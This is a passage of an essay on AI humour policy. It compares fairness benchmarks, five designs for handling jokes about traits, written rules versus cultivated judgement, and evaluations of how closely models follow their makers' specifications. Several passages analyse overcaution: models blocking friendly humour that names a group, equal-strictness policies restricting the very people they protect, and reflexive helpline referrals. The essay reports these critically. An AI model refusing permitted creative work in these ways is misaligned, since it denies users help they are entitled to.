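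The researchers score two abilities. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in which the groups do differ and picks the right group 600 times. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60. Suppose it also answers 1,000 questions in which the groups should be treated alike, and wrongly singles one out 300 times. Its contextual awareness is the 600 correct distinctions divided by the sum of those 600 and the 300 it drew where the groups should have been treated alike:

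$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{600}{600 + 300} \approx 0.67$$

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored almost perfectly on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. Prompts to notice differences could raise it, but led the models to draw distinctions where none were warranted. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can tell a model when a distinction is appropriate.

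These were multiple-choice questions, half of them explicitly about the United States, and none asked for a joke. The test also leaves out reclaimed slurs, which matter to a poet who wants "crippled" in the first line. Ranking harms doesn't determine which requests to refuse, since the joke about the wheelchair user may be more harmful than the one about the briefcase, but both may be mild enough to write.

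Kim and colleagues cite this work to support a mixed position. They want one standard for malicious requests, so a model would refuse a gay person's malicious joke about straight people as well as the reverse. They also want models to stop blocking friendly humour just because it names a group. But they don't want a model to judge an existing joke the same way whoever tells it, since the same words can mean different things from different speakers. They want the model to admit uncertainty and seek more context.

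That position is consistent only if someone can first decide which requests are malicious. Kim and colleagues' malicious templates include requests to mock a person's appearance, as the birthday limerick does. If the wording alone makes the request malicious, a model following a single standard would refuse it. If the user's consent makes it friendly, the model has to consider context before applying the standard, not only when judging finished jokes. The second reading fits better with their view that a model should consider the whole situation.

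Their advice to seek context also conflicts with OpenAI's objection to questioning users about intent. A useful compromise is to ask a question that would improve the joke anyway. Asking "What's he like, and will he be there?" helps a friend write a roast, and the answer may reveal that the subject is a classmate who knows nothing about it.

### Five designs and the four requests

A company could build these ideas into a policy in several ways. The assistant could treat every trait as it treats the least protected one (equal permission) or as it treats the most protected one (equal strictness). The table compares these two designs with three others: a closed list that names disability but not weight, a policy that judges each piece by its target and likely use, and settings that users or developers control.

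| Design | Birthday limerick | Clinic sketch | Classroom rhyme | Ward poem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list | Writes it | Writes it | Refuses if a stammer counts as a disability | Unclear |
| Equal permission | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |
| Equal strictness | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Probably softens it |
| Target and likely use | Writes it | Writes it | Refuses | Writes it |
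| Settings | Writes it if the setting allows | Writes it if the setting allows | Writes it unless a fixed rule forbids it | Writes it if the setting allows |

A closed list is predictable, which helps a developer decide whether a model suits a school, and it is easy to apply the same way in every product. But using one means deliberately giving up swap consistency, and the list does not cover fat pupils.

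A policy of equal permission suits a comedian writing for adults, who gets help with any subject and doesn't have to argue about which groups are powerful. It fails when a bully wants a rhyme mocking a classmate, because allowing jokes about every pupil equally doesn't protect the one he has chosen.

Equal strictness might be reasonable in a toy for small children, who lose little if it won't write a roast. In other products, it most restricts the people it is meant to protect. A fat comedian or a deaf poet couldn't get help writing about their own lives, though the rule would hardly affect a thin comedian who jokes about airports. The objection in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* to singling out certain insults gives no reason to prefer equal permission or equal strictness, since both treat every trait alike.

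Judging the target and likely use gives the best answer to all four requests, but these requests make the approach look better than it is, because few bullies would admit their purpose as the user with the classroom rhyme does. When the assistant has to guess, it might guess differently on another try. The approach therefore makes the assistant's reasons more consistent, but may make its answers to a repeated request somewhat less so. It also requires a model that can distinguish the seller in the clinic sketch from the person writing him.

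Settings let people with different tastes use one assistant. Someone who enjoys brutal jokes about their own chemotherapy can have them, and someone who dreads the subject can avoid it. But a setting records only what the user will accept, so a bully would switch it on whether or not the target of the jokes would accept them. Many users also never open the settings, so the company still has to choose a default.

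The most promising policy combines two of these. The assistant would judge the target and likely use, and users could set how harsh they like their humour, but no setting would unlock material for tormenting a third person. Two users with different settings might then get different limericks from the same prompt. That would break repeat consistency across users, but either user could explain the difference.

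### Written rules and cultivated judgement

Companies also have to decide how much of such a policy to write down. OpenAI argues that written rules are useful even for a very capable model, because intelligence doesn't settle disputes about values. A model also has only the conversation to work from, which rarely covers the user's full situation, so a specific rule can make its answers to similar requests more alike. OpenAI adds that if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the limits should be. When rules are published, a company also has to change them openly, so a user who gets a limerick in May and a refusal in June can check whether the rule changed or the model made a mistake.

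Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But it generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation and a model may learn more from a rule than its maker intended. Its example is a company that trains a model always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of thing that cares more about covering itself than about the user. A model trained this way would send helpline numbers to the woman writing about short sleeves.

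The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for all of them. That is sensible for a single request, but if people asking for harsh jokes about trait B are more often hostile than those asking about trait A, the best response to otherwise identical requests may differ. A company that wants swap consistency would need a rule telling the model to treat the two requests alike anyway.

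The two approaches are closer than they sound. OpenAI's document includes examples and factors to weigh, and OpenAI admits that rules won't capture everything that matters. Anthropic has a few absolute prohibitions, on things like weapons capable of mass casualties, but none is about jokes.

Readers can apply the same written rule differently. Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The researchers also found cases in which very different answers all complied. A savage clinic sketch and a gentle one might both comply, and then a writer couldn't use the Spec to predict which one to expect.

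A model should rely mostly on judgement for humour, because small changes in target and purpose matter so much. Written rules are still useful for the few requests it should refuse no matter who asks, and for promises such as telling users when it has softened a piece.

### How closely models follow their own rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their makers' documents. The researchers wrote prompts for each statement in three companies' documents and had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The ranking is weak evidence about today's assistants, because the Anthropic document was the constitution of 2023 and Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022.

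These averages can't be used as scores for OpenAI's hate and abuse rules. SpecEval used 20 prompts for each statement, which is too few to compare two rules closely. If a model complied on 16 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the results don't predict how often users will see a violation.

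Their judges sometimes applied a rule so literally that they defeated its purpose. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend who had collapsed beside a pool, the judges marked models down for giving CPR instructions. A judge that literal could fail a model for roasting the deaf professor who asked for it. Human raters weren't a firm standard either. Three people who judged 60 answers agreed little more than chance would predict, though the researchers think this is partly because most of the answers complied, which lowers the agreement statistic.

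OpenAI's own tests, published in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, using the Spec and a short marking guide for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance or by how often users send similar ones. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it gives an overview but can't establish how well a model handles insults about disability.

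Testing can also change the rules companies write for their models. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan points out that it is easier to check whether a model never produces certain content than whether it balanced two principles well. Chan wants companies to report how closely their models follow their written rules, but warns that pressure to score well could lead companies to make the rules vaguer or leave out difficult ones. For comic writing, a company might also be tempted to keep a list of forbidden insults because compliance is easy to score, even if considering whom a joke targets would give better answers.

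A fairer test for humour would use two kinds of paired requests. In the first kind, only the trait would change, as when a fat user and a bald user each want a roast for their own party, and the answers should match. In the second, only the purpose would change, as when one user wants a rhyme about his own stammer for a wedding speech and another wants one to chant at a classmate who stammers, and the answers should differ. The second kind is needed because a model that refused everything would pass every pair of the first kind.
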